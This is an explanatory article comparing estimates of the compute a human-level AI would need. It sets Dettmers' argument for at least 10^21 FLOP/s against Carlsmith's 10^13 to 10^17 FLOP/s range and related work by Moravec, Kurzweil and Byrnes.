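# How much compute human-level AI needs: the 10^21 FLOP/s estimate and the case for a wider range

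## What an estimate of required compute measures

An estimate of the compute required for human-level AI is an estimate of how much arithmetic a machine would have to do, and how fast, to perform human cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Most are made by converting the activity of cells in the human brain, the one system that clearly performs all of those tasks, into equivalent arithmetic on a digital computer. The AI forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil compared estimates for the brain with the growth of computer hardware to judge when machines might catch up.

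Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey that the research group AI Impacts put online in July 2015 and last revised in July 2019. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, delivers 100 times the lowest estimate. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, would have to be more than 10 billion times faster to reach the highest.

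AI Impacts collected these estimates without reviewing them and remarked that some did not look credible even at first sight, so the range should not be read as a margin of error. Many of the estimates come from a table in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, and both ends of the range have little support there. The 10^28 comes from a single 2006 calculation by Tuszynski, which treats the states of microtubules (protein filaments inside cells) as bits that switch within nanoseconds. The 10^12 is the bottom of a range that Ralph Merkle obtained in 1989 by scaling up from the retina. Merkle counted "operations", while other authors in the table counted synaptic operations or processor instructions, and a good part of the spread may come from these differences. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the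 Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) even lists Tuszynski's estimate at 10^21, seven orders of magnitude lower than the table does.

The span includes the estimate of at least 10^21 FLOP/s from *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (Dettmers, 2015) and the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible. Comparing them requires knowing what each one measures.

### Operations and operations per second

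A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Multiplying that rate by a time in seconds gives a total in FLOP.

Writers on AI often use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either quantity, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes "FLOP" for totals and "FLOP/s" for rates. Confusing the two can greatly change how much hardware an estimate seems to require. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI work, has a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 10^15 FLOP/s, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. Real programs almost never sustain that peak, but if they did, one H100 would perform a total of 10^21 FLOP in 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about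 11.6 days. A rate of 10^21 FLOP/s would require a million H100s running at once for as long as the system was thinking. Over 11.6 days, they would perform 10^27 FLOP.

Dividing a total in FLOP by a rate in FLOP/s gives a time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took on the order of 10^23 FLOP to train, and a common guess for the brain is 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain would do the same amount of arithmetic in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. People do confuse totals with rates, and could misread this result as meaning that GPT-3 used ten million times more compute than a brain.

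The compute needed for human-level performance is expressed as a rate because the tasks have deadlines. Carlsmith's examples include producing working code within an hour of reading a description of a complex software problem, and taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. A machine with a tenth of the necessary FLOP/s could in principle write the same review, but it would take ten weeks. Running compute, the rate a finished system needs to work at about human speed, therefore depends on both the task and how quickly it must be done.

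FLOP/s also measures only one of the resources a computer needs. If memory is too small, or data cannot reach the arithmetic units quickly enough, those units sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the brain, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so he had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and he warns that readers cannot tell directly from his figures which actual computers would be sufficient.

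### Running a system and training it

Modern AI systems are mostly artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Developers find good values for those numbers by training the network, which means running it on many examples and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Training compute is the total FLOP this process uses.

Training a network can take vastly more compute than running it. ResNet-152, a network that recognises the contents of photographs, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played almost five million games against itself in training, while a user who wants a game needs it to play only one.

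The brain estimates, including the 10^21 figure, are estimates of running compute, the rate at which a machine would have to operate once somebody had found the right software. They leave out what it would take to find that software. A laboratory might own hardware fast enough to run a human-level system and still lack the compute or the data to train one. Training consists largely of running the system over and over, so training compute depends on running compute, but estimating one from the other also requires assumptions about how much experience the system needs.

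### The simplest calculation from the brain

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, usually rounded to 10^11 in estimates. A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. Branching extensions of the cell body, called dendrites, collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries outgoing ones. The axon splits at its end, and each branch meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse, usually on one of that neuron's dendrites.

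A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and an electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is one way the brain learns.

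The usual calculation counts how often a spike arrives at a synapse. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. If the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 events per second

at the low end, and

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 events per second

at the high end.

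The firing rate is lower than in older estimates, which often assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith prefers the lower figures mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. Even on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, the average was only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted did use rates between 1 and 10, but recordings from living brains may over-represent the most active cells and miss many that hardly fire. If the true average were 10, the top of the range would rise to 10^16 events per second, a modest change compared with the spread of published estimates.

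The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so anyone making an estimate must decide how many FLOP to count for each event. That decision is in effect a claim about which details of the biology matter. The lowest figure in common use is one FLOP, which covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-like circuits, counted 40 FLOP to include the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between inputs within the dendrites. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOP.

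Some simulations advance in fixed steps, often of a millisecond, and update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With firing rates this low, nearly all of those updates are to synapses where no spike has just arrived, and the simulation needs at least a thousand times as much compute as an event-driven one.

| What the charge covers | Charge | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
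|---|---|---|
| Adding the synaptic weight | 1 FLOP per event | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Rise and fall of the effect over 20 milliseconds | 40 FLOP per event | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^16 |
| Interactions within the dendrites | 1,000 FLOP per event | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| The simplest update, at every step | 1 FLOP per synapse per millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 |

All four rows use the same synapse counts, and the first three also use the same firing rates. Their estimates still range from 10^13 to 10^18, and more detailed models of the neuron would give higher ones. Better counts of cells and spikes would narrow the range in each row but would not determine which row to use.

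### Copying a brain, matching it, and the least that would do

A figure in FLOP/s for "the brain" can be an estimate of at least three different things: the compute needed to copy a brain, an amount sufficient to match its performance, or the minimum any design could need to match it. These are easy to confuse because they share a unit.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the compute needed to copy a brain in software. They call the copy an emulation if it reproduces the internal workings of the original, as opposed to a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. The compute required depends on how detailed the copy is. Their table starts at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons. It gives 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^22 for the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, 10^25 with the cell's chemistry added, and 10^43 for the random behaviour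 of single molecules. (The inputs they list for the spiking network, 10^15 connections at 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second, multiply to 10^19.) Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the study expected the necessary level to be between the spiking network and the cell chemistry, a range of seven orders of magnitude. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's large AI computing site, could run a human emulation of moderate detail, with five electrical compartments per neuron, though memory and the links between chips could be tighter limits than arithmetic.

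Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. The computer need not work as the brain does. He compares this to deciding how many bricks to buy for a bridge when the only existing bridge across the river contains 100,000. The builder can infer from the old bridge that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a cleverer design would need only 20,000.

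He is also wary of asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain. If the old bridge were made of steel, the number of bricks equivalent to it would have no obvious meaning until someone said what the comparison was for. Some authors accept this and use the brain only as a yardstick. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of civilisations, uses 10^16 FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent" and adds that a computer would not reproduce a human mind just by running at that speed.

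An estimate of the compute needed to copy the brain gives at most an upper bound on the minimum compute needed for human-level AI. Suppose that a copy at some level of detail performs as well as the original and runs on C FLOP/s. Then the minimum across all possible designs, M, can be no larger than C (M ≤ C). M could be much smaller, because the copy is only one design and others might need less compute. If the copy leaves out something that matters and fails to perform as well as the original, the compute it uses does not bound M.

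The compute needed to simulate a system depends on how much detail the simulation reproduces, which may have little to do with how much useful computation the system performs. The Z80 is a simple processor from the 1970s, and a cheap modern chip can reproduce its behaviour exactly by tracking the numbers it stores and the instructions it carries out. Simulating the physics of its circuits would take vastly more arithmetic and yield the same outputs. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page noted that simulating a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand small ones in real time takes a very powerful computer, yet hardly anyone would say that the molecules compute more than a Z80 does.

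A lower bound needs an argument that covers designs nobody has built. Carlsmith observes that it is generally easier to show that a compute budget is enough than that it is strictly required. One possible argument for a lower bound comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report. He expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to the greatest possible efficiency, using most of its resources to do so. If he is right, a computer could not do those tasks with much less computation than the brain uses, so an estimate of the brain's computation would also help estimate the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but inferring a machine's minimum from the brain's computation requires it or something similar.

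## The argument that the brain needs at least 10^21 FLOP/s

Tim Dettmers, who built software for training neural networks across many graphics chips, published his estimate in July 2015 as a reply to Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's computing power by 2020 and AI to reach human intelligence by 2030. Dettmers thought the brain did far more computation than Kurzweil assumed. He concluded that this century would probably not bring a technological singularity, a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.

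Dettmers describes Kurzweil's method as the usual count of spikes arriving at synapses, with an average firing rate of about 200 spikes a second. In this account, synapses do all the computing, and the rest of the neuron only carries the results and adds them up. Dettmers objects that dendrites process the signals they carry, that neurons can learn without firing, and that they switch genes on and off to suit the task. His estimate includes only the processing in dendrites. His description omits the 1,000 calculations per event that Kurzweil allowed for interactions within dendrites, so they disagree about how much computing dendrites do.

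Dettmers also claims that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about every year, so Kurzweil, relying on the science of 2005, used less than 1% of what was known ten years later. Dettmers does not explain how to measure this knowledge, and his calculation does not depend on the claim.

### A neuron as a small convolutional network

When the charge in part of a dendrite passes a critical level, the dendrite can produce its own electrical pulse, called a dendritic spike. The pulse opens channels in neighbouring branches, which strengthens the signals there. If the pulse is strong enough when it reaches the cell body, it may set off an ordinary spike. Otherwise, the channels it opened may allow neighbouring branches to set one off a moment later.

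Researchers had known about dendritic spikes for years, but only a few teams could record them, because it requires attaching a tiny probe to a dendrite under a microscope. Dettmers dates the decisive evidence to 2013, when Smith and colleagues reported in *Nature* that dendritic spikes make neurons in the cortex more selective about which stimuli they respond to.

Because a neuron of this kind has thresholds in its branches as well as at its cell body, Dettmers compares it to a two-layer convolutional network, a type of neural network used mainly for images. In each layer, a small grid of weights called a filter moves across the input. At every position, the program multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. One filter might give a high total wherever the image contains a vertical edge. The program then applies a non-linearity, a function such as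 max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, so the result changes little if an object shifts by a few pixels.

In Dettmers' comparison, dendritic branches act as the filter. A dendritic spike works roughly like max-pooling, because one strong signal raises its neighbours towards its own level.

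He builds the comparison on the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, a description of how neurons turn input into spikes, for which Dettmers relies on a 2014 article by Brunel, Hakim and Richardson. He extends the model to include dendrites, and it then runs as follows:

1. **Weighting.** The effect of a spike at a synapse depends on the amount of chemical transmitter it releases and on the number of receptors waiting for it, so the model multiplies the two.
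2. **Filtering.** Charge spreads through the dendrites and lingers until the cell pumps it out. What happens in a branch therefore depends on recent activity in the branches around it, and the model represents this with a filter that covers several branches and several time steps.
3. **Non-linearity.** The model reduces the filtered input to one number for each dendrite. Another filter, this time over time steps alone, combines these at the cell body, and a further non-linearity turns the result into a firing rate.
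4. **Probabilistic firing.** A neuron that reaches its threshold usually fires, but not always. The model draws spikes at random from a Poisson process, which produces events at a given average rate. Dettmers likens this to dropout, a technique in which engineers randomly silence parts of a network during training so that no part comes to rely too heavily on another.

The spikes release transmitter at other neurons' synapses, and the cycle begins again.

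Dettmers says he chose this model over other good ones mainly because it is so close to deep learning. Brain simulations usually describe the spread of charge with differential equations, which a computer can solve approximately with little arithmetic. He accepts that this method reproduces the activity of real neurons well enough, but objects that nobody can use it to learn the weights, so the simulated brain has no meaningful memories. His model uses convolution, which takes much more arithmetic, but engineers know how to train networks that use it. His figure is therefore the compute needed for one design that he thinks could learn, not the minimum needed to reproduce the brain's electrical activity.

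He later agreed with a reader that a neuron is more like a single filter than a whole layer of them, and that this would change his estimate.

### Deriving the figure

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, writes out the calculation in order to dispute it:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

| Factor | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10^10 | Neurons in an adult brain |
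| 200 | Times per second that each neuron repeats the calculation |
| 10,000 | Synapses on a typical neuron |
| 5 | Recent time steps for which each synapse's input still matters |
| 5 | Branches on each dendrite |
| 50 | Dendrites on each neuron |
| 5 | Recent time steps for which activity in each branch still matters |

The first pair of brackets gives the size of the input, 50,000 numbers, and the second gives the size of the filter, 1,250 numbers. When a reader asked why he multiplied them, Dettmers gave the standard rule for counting the multiplications in a convolution. The computer applies the whole filter at every position of the input, so an input of N × M numbers and a filter of n × m numbers take about N × M × n × m multiplications.

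One pass through a neuron therefore takes 50,000 × 1,250 = 62.5 million operations. At 200 passes a second, each neuron takes 12.5 billion operations per second, and all 86 billion neurons take 1.075 × 10^21.

Dettmers says that biology offers no single sensible value for the number of time steps, so he bases his figure of five on psychology experiments that measure how quickly people recognise things. People can take in some information from an image unconsciously in about 20 milliseconds. Conscious recognition of an object takes at least 65 milliseconds, and reliable recognition takes 80 to 200. He reasons that by then the information must have reached all the neurons involved. At the usual video rate of 30 frames a second, 80 to 200 milliseconds is 2.4 to 6 frames, and he settles on five. The number appears twice in the formula, so it contributes a factor of 25. Using 2.4 or 6 instead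 would make that factor about 6 or 36, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

Combining these steps with 200 passes a second is harder to justify. Five video frames last 167 milliseconds, but a neuron that updates 200 times a second takes five steps in only 25 milliseconds. Using the frame rate throughout the calculation would lower the total to about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The 200 has two possible meanings. Dettmers gives it as the average firing rate in Kurzweil's method, which is at least 200 times higher than the brain's energy supply seems to allow. Byrnes reads it as the number of times per second that a simulation must update each neuron, and finds that reasonable.

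On this reading, much of the gap between Dettmers and lower estimates comes from the dendrites. His formula implies 8.6 × 10^14 synapses, which is within the usual range. Updating each synapse 200 times a second, at one operation per update, takes 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as a simple simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond. The dendritic branches and the two sets of time steps multiply this by 6,250, or almost four orders of magnitude.

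### Large cells and small ones

Real neurons differ greatly from the average one in the formula. About 50 billion of them are granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum. This structure at the back of the brain holds roughly three-quarters of all neurons, and Dettmers argues that it contributes to abstract thought as well as to movement. He gives a granule cell about 15 synapses and four dendrites with three branches each. One pass then costs

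(15 × 5) × (3 × 4 × 5) = 4,500 operations.

The cerebellum also contains about 100 million Purkinje cells, which Dettmers considers by far the most complex neurons in the brain. Each has about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, with ten branches per dendrite in his model. One pass costs

(100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) = 2.5 × 10^10 operations,

as much as for 5.6 million granule cells.

At 200 passes a second, the granule cells together would take 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s and the Purkinje cells 5 × 10^20. If the remaining 36 billion neurons match the average in the formula, they add another 4.5 × 10^20. The total is 9.5 × 10^20, so treating cell types more carefully barely changes the original estimate. Leaving out the cerebellum would lower it by less than an order of magnitude. Multiplying synapses by branches matters far more, because that step is why the large cells need so much compute.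 Byrnes rejects it because each synapse sits on only one branch.

The numbers of synapses and dendrites are also less settled than the formula suggests. Earlier in his post, Dettmers puts the whole brain at about 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites, whereas the formula implies 860 trillion and 4.3 trillion. Using the earlier totals would reduce the estimate to about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times less. The formula's synapse total is more credible than the earlier one because it agrees with the usual count. The earlier dendrite total works out at 3.5 per neuron instead of 50, and changing only that number would reduce the estimate to about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

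Others have reached similar figures. A reader of the post pointed to a talk in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, estimated the brain's compute at 10^18 to 10^20 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that reproducing the detailed electrical behaviour of every neuron would take 10^22 FLOP/s, which is higher than Dettmers' figure.

### Why Dettmers calls it a lower bound

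Dettmers counts only the best-understood electrical and chemical signalling. He lists a dozen processes that he leaves out, though he believes they all contribute to the brain's information processing.

When a neuron fires, the electrical pulse also travels backwards into its dendrites, where it helps to adjust the synapses. Dettmers leaves these backward signals out of his estimate, but thinks that including them might almost double the total. He also leaves out the electrical synapses that connect some neurons directly, the exact shape of the dendrites, and the processing in dendritic spines (the small mushroom-shaped outgrowths on which synapses sit).

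Others take place inside the cell, which contains about 10 billion proteins. In one well-studied case, a transmitter opens a channel that lets calcium into the neuron. The calcium starts a chain of reactions between proteins that ends with the cell adding more receptors at the synapse, so later signals through that synapse have a larger effect. Other chains of reactions reach the cell's DNA and change which proteins the cell makes. The last item on the list is glia, the brain's cells other than neurons.

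Dettmers leaves these processes out because some would make the model too complicated, some work in ways peculiar to a few circuits, and some have too little evidence behind them to write equations. He says that protein production and gene regulation increase the brain's complexity by orders of magnitude, but offers no calculation. He also says that neurons alter their genomes from day to day. When a reader asked for evidence, he cited a paper that he acknowledged was mostly about methylation, in which chemical marks attached to a gene affect how active it is without changing its sequence.

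The estimate also leaves out learning, so 10^21 FLOP/s would run a brain that responds to what it sees and hears but never learns from it. Dettmers models how signals pass forward through the brain and includes no computation for forming memories, because nobody knows how the brain forms them.

Dettmers calls the result a lower bound because adding any of these omitted processes can only raise the total, provided that all the factors in the formula are correct. If a factor is too high, the true total could still be below his estimate. The only omission he quantifies would at most double the total, while multiplying by 250 branches would make it 250 times too high if that step is unnecessary.

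One reader used transistors to make the same point as the earlier Z80 comparison, that the compute needed for a detailed simulation does not show how much useful computation takes place. Dettmers called this a good point and added that engineers can remove 90% of a deep learning network's parameters without making it less capable. He still thought that the apparently useless processing belonged in the estimate, because a learning system may have to try many useless patterns before it finds useful ones, much as evolution works through random variations. This is a reasonable explanation of why learning takes so much compute, but if a finished system can do without the surplus, the surplus belongs in an estimate of training compute.

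### The argument from evolution

Dettmers argues that engineers should not expect to find a design that does the brain's work with far fewer operations.

His main reason is that brains need a lot of energy. He writes that each species has almost exactly as many neurons as its diet can support. Humans could support so many only because they learned to cook, which in effect digests part of the food in advance. Natural selection should be strongest on the organ that needs the most energy, so he infers that brains process information nearly as well as anything could on the same energy supply.

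Dettmers finds support for this in anatomy. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, arranged in circuits that appear to suit particular functions. Species whose ancestors separated hundreds of millions of years ago still share some of these circuits, which he takes as a sign that evolution has found nothing better for those tasks. The equivalent in deep learning would be 10,000 different network designs, carefully combined. He considers it arrogant that engineers hope to do as well with one simple, general design when they do not yet understand how the brain learns.

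Like Christiano's suggestion about the brain's efficiency, this argument treats an estimate of the brain's compute as a guide to the minimum a machine needs. But the evidence about food concerns energy, while the estimate counts floating-point operations. A process that takes a neuron almost no energy may take a digital computer millions of multiplications to imitate. So even if the brain uses energy very efficiently, a machine could get the same results with far less arithmetic than simulating that brain would take.

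LeCun had compared the problem to flight. A bird's wing is extremely complicated, but the principle behind an aeroplane's wing is simple, and aeroplanes fly well. Dettmers agrees that a machine need not copy every detail of the brain, but he thinks it is hard to know where to stop simplifying. If a neuron does resemble a convolutional network, he sees no good reason to assume that something simpler will do.

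He also calls the claim that better algorithms are possible unfalsifiable. Building one would prove it, but no number of failures would disprove it. His own claim is easier to test, since a single human-level system running on 10^18 FLOP/s would refute it. Being easier to test counts in its favour as a scientific claim but doesn't make it more likely to be true. The minimum is 10^21 FLOP/s only if better algorithms are impossible, and the difficulty of ruling them out is not evidence that they are impossible.

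By 2015, neural networks could beat people at naming the objects in certain collections of photographs, using far less compute than Dettmers attributes to the brain. He replied that naming things is not the purpose of human vision. Someone looking out of a window may not know what a plant is called, but can judge how much sun and water it needs, how fast it grows and how its leaves would feel. He expected specialised programs to match people at particular tasks on modest hardware, but thought a system would need the brain's full computing power to understand many subjects and apply what it knows about one to another. His reply relied on what the networks of 2015 could not do, so it weakens each time a single system using less compute than he attributes to the brain gains one of those abilities.

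### From a rate to a date

To estimate when computers might reach 10^21 FLOP/s, Dettmers starts from Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest supercomputer. The official ranking uses the LINPACK benchmark, which tests arithmetic on large tables of numbers. It favours machines that calculate quickly even if they are slow to move data between their parts. Dettmers prefers HPCG, which requires more data movement and better reflects the performance of practical programs. On HPCG, Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

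The brain estimate is about 1.85 million times higher. Since 2^21 is about 2.1 million, computers would have to double in speed roughly 21 times. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Time per doubling | Time for 21 doublings | Date, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 22 years | 2037 |
| 1.8 years | 38 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | 63 years | 2078 |

Dettmers attributes the 2037 date to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But 21 doublings by 2037 would require one almost every year. At one every two years, they would take until 2057, later than the 2053 date he gets from the average growth of the previous 60 years.

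Dettmers considers 2078 the most realistic of the three. The capacity of the connections between a supercomputer's processors doubles only about every three years, and he expects it to become the main limit. Deep learning puts a heavy load on these connections because machines that train a network together must keep exchanging its parameters. This exchange is needed only during training, but a brain-like system spread over many machines would also have to pass signals between them while it ran. Dettmers does not estimate how much capacity that would take.

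He adds that even a date after 2100 might be roughly right, because HPCG still overstates how fast these machines run deep learning and his figure for the brain is a lower bound. If performance doubles every three years, the shortfall would have to be about 160 times larger to move the date from 2078 to 2100. He later became even more pessimistic, citing the physical limits of computing in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025).

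Small errors in the brain estimate don't change the dates much. An error of one order of magnitude amounts to 3.3 doublings, or ten years at the slowest of his three rates. An error of six orders of magnitude would remove almost the entire wait. If the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, which is in the middle of Carlsmith's plausible range, Tianhe-2 was less than one doubling short of it in 2015.

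## The argument for 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil published estimates far below 10^21 FLOP/s years before Dettmers wrote. Joseph Carlsmith examined their methods and others in his 2020 report and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also disputes Dettmers' arithmetic, has since argued that 10^14 FLOP/s would be more than enough.

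### Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's compute by starting with a part of the nervous system whose work a computer could do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and took its job to be detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith reports that Moravec put this at 10^9 calculations a second and multiplied by about 10^5 to get 10^14 for the whole brain.

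Moravec did not have to decide how many operations to count for each event in a neuron. Retinal cells may be as complicated as Dettmers believes, but their internal details don't matter if a program turns the same images into the same signals. The estimate depends instead on whether the program does everything the retina does, and on how closely the rest of the brain resembles the retina.

In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005 he derived the figure of 200 from a reset time of five milliseconds. That would make 200 a second the maximum rate for a connection, whereas Dettmers took it for the average firing rate. The same 10^14 connections would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 events a second at the 0.1 to 1 spikes a second that Carlsmith prefers.

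Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event and put the upper bound at 10^19 calculations a second for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality. His estimates for only doing the brain's work used Moravec's approach and were much lower. Lloyd Watts had built computer models of the brain regions that locate sounds, and Kurzweil scaled these up to the whole brain to get 10^14 calculations a second. A University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons from the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. In 2012 he divided the neocortex into units he called pattern recognisers, each needing 3,000 calculations per cycle and running 100 cycles a second. His total of 10^14 implies about 300 million of them.

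Carlsmith lists nine estimates, including Kurzweil's from 1999, that use the usual method of counting spikes arriving at synapses. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s, mostly because they are based on different synapse counts and firing rates. All nine share this method, so their rough agreement does little to confirm it.

### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that they were not a representative sample and may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their field as a whole. His summary of the full study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), describes four ways to use the brain to estimate how much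 compute would be enough.

He gives most weight to adding up the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals therefore reproduces the cell's contribution, however much of its chemistry the model omits. Dettmers expected the chemistry inside cells to push the true figure far above his estimate. Under Carlsmith's rule, the chemistry adds only the computation needed to predict its effect on outgoing signals, and that amount could be small even in a cell with billions of proteins.

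**Standard signalling** has two parts. The first is the effect of spikes arriving at synapses, for which Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per event gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP and leaves some margin for complications such as the randomness of transmitter release. At some synapses a spike releases transmitter less than 10% of the time, and at others more than 90%. Carlsmith guesses that imitating this randomness would take little compute, but Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain uses it in more complex ways.

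These operations don't need to be very precise. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and another estimated that a neuron's voltage has six or seven bits of resolution. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, while a standard floating-point operation uses 32 bits.

The second part is working out when each neuron fires. Neurons are 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer than synapses, so this might seem a minor addition. But a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, at most about once a second on average, while a simulation may have to update each neuron 1,000 times a second or more. The two differences roughly cancel. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 for the whole brain. The upper figure would pay for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's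 membrane, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. (A far larger model of a single cortical neuron would raise the total to about 10^21.)

The compute needed for **learning** is harder to estimate. Carlsmith finds that various models of learning fit within the same range, and some of the changes involved are slow, so a simulation could update them less often. One expert he consulted later argued for a figure at the top of the range. The expert assumed about ten quantities in each compartment of a neuron, changing about 100 times a second, and estimated that simulating them would take roughly 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses. He said his estimate would be much lower for a brain that did not have to learn or form memories.

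**Other signalling** includes chemicals that drift between cells, electrical synapses, the electric fields around active neurons, and signals from glia. Carlsmith accepts that some of these mechanisms may be important, but he doubts that they add much to the total, because each is slower than a spike, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly involved in performing tasks. Most of the experts who had a view did not expect them to do the bulk of the brain's information processing.

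The main weakness of this method is that nobody can check whether a simplified neuron is good enough. Researchers cannot record all of a neuron's inputs at once in a living brain, and they do not know what task most circuits perform. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith notes that a shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to be the main obstacle.

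Better recordings might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor. They could observe and alter everything in the simulation, but the methods revealed patterns in the data without usefully explaining how the chip processed information.

With so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends heavily on their starting point. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want a reason to add detail, while others, including Dettmers, start with the full complexity of the cell and want a reason to leave anything out. Carlsmith finds the arguments for going below 10^13 stronger than those for going above 10^17. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so modelling each one separately may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to work within limits on the brain's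 size, energy use and growth, and could never redesign it from scratch.

### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also reworks Moravec's calculation. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells capture more of this and need far more compute. Scaled up to the roughly one million cells that send signals from the eye to the brain, they would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

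Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty. The ratio between them ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this ratio gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, while the estimate based on neural networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

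Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low. The amount of compute the networks use depends on how their designers built them, and nobody has shown that a program using less compute could not do the same work.

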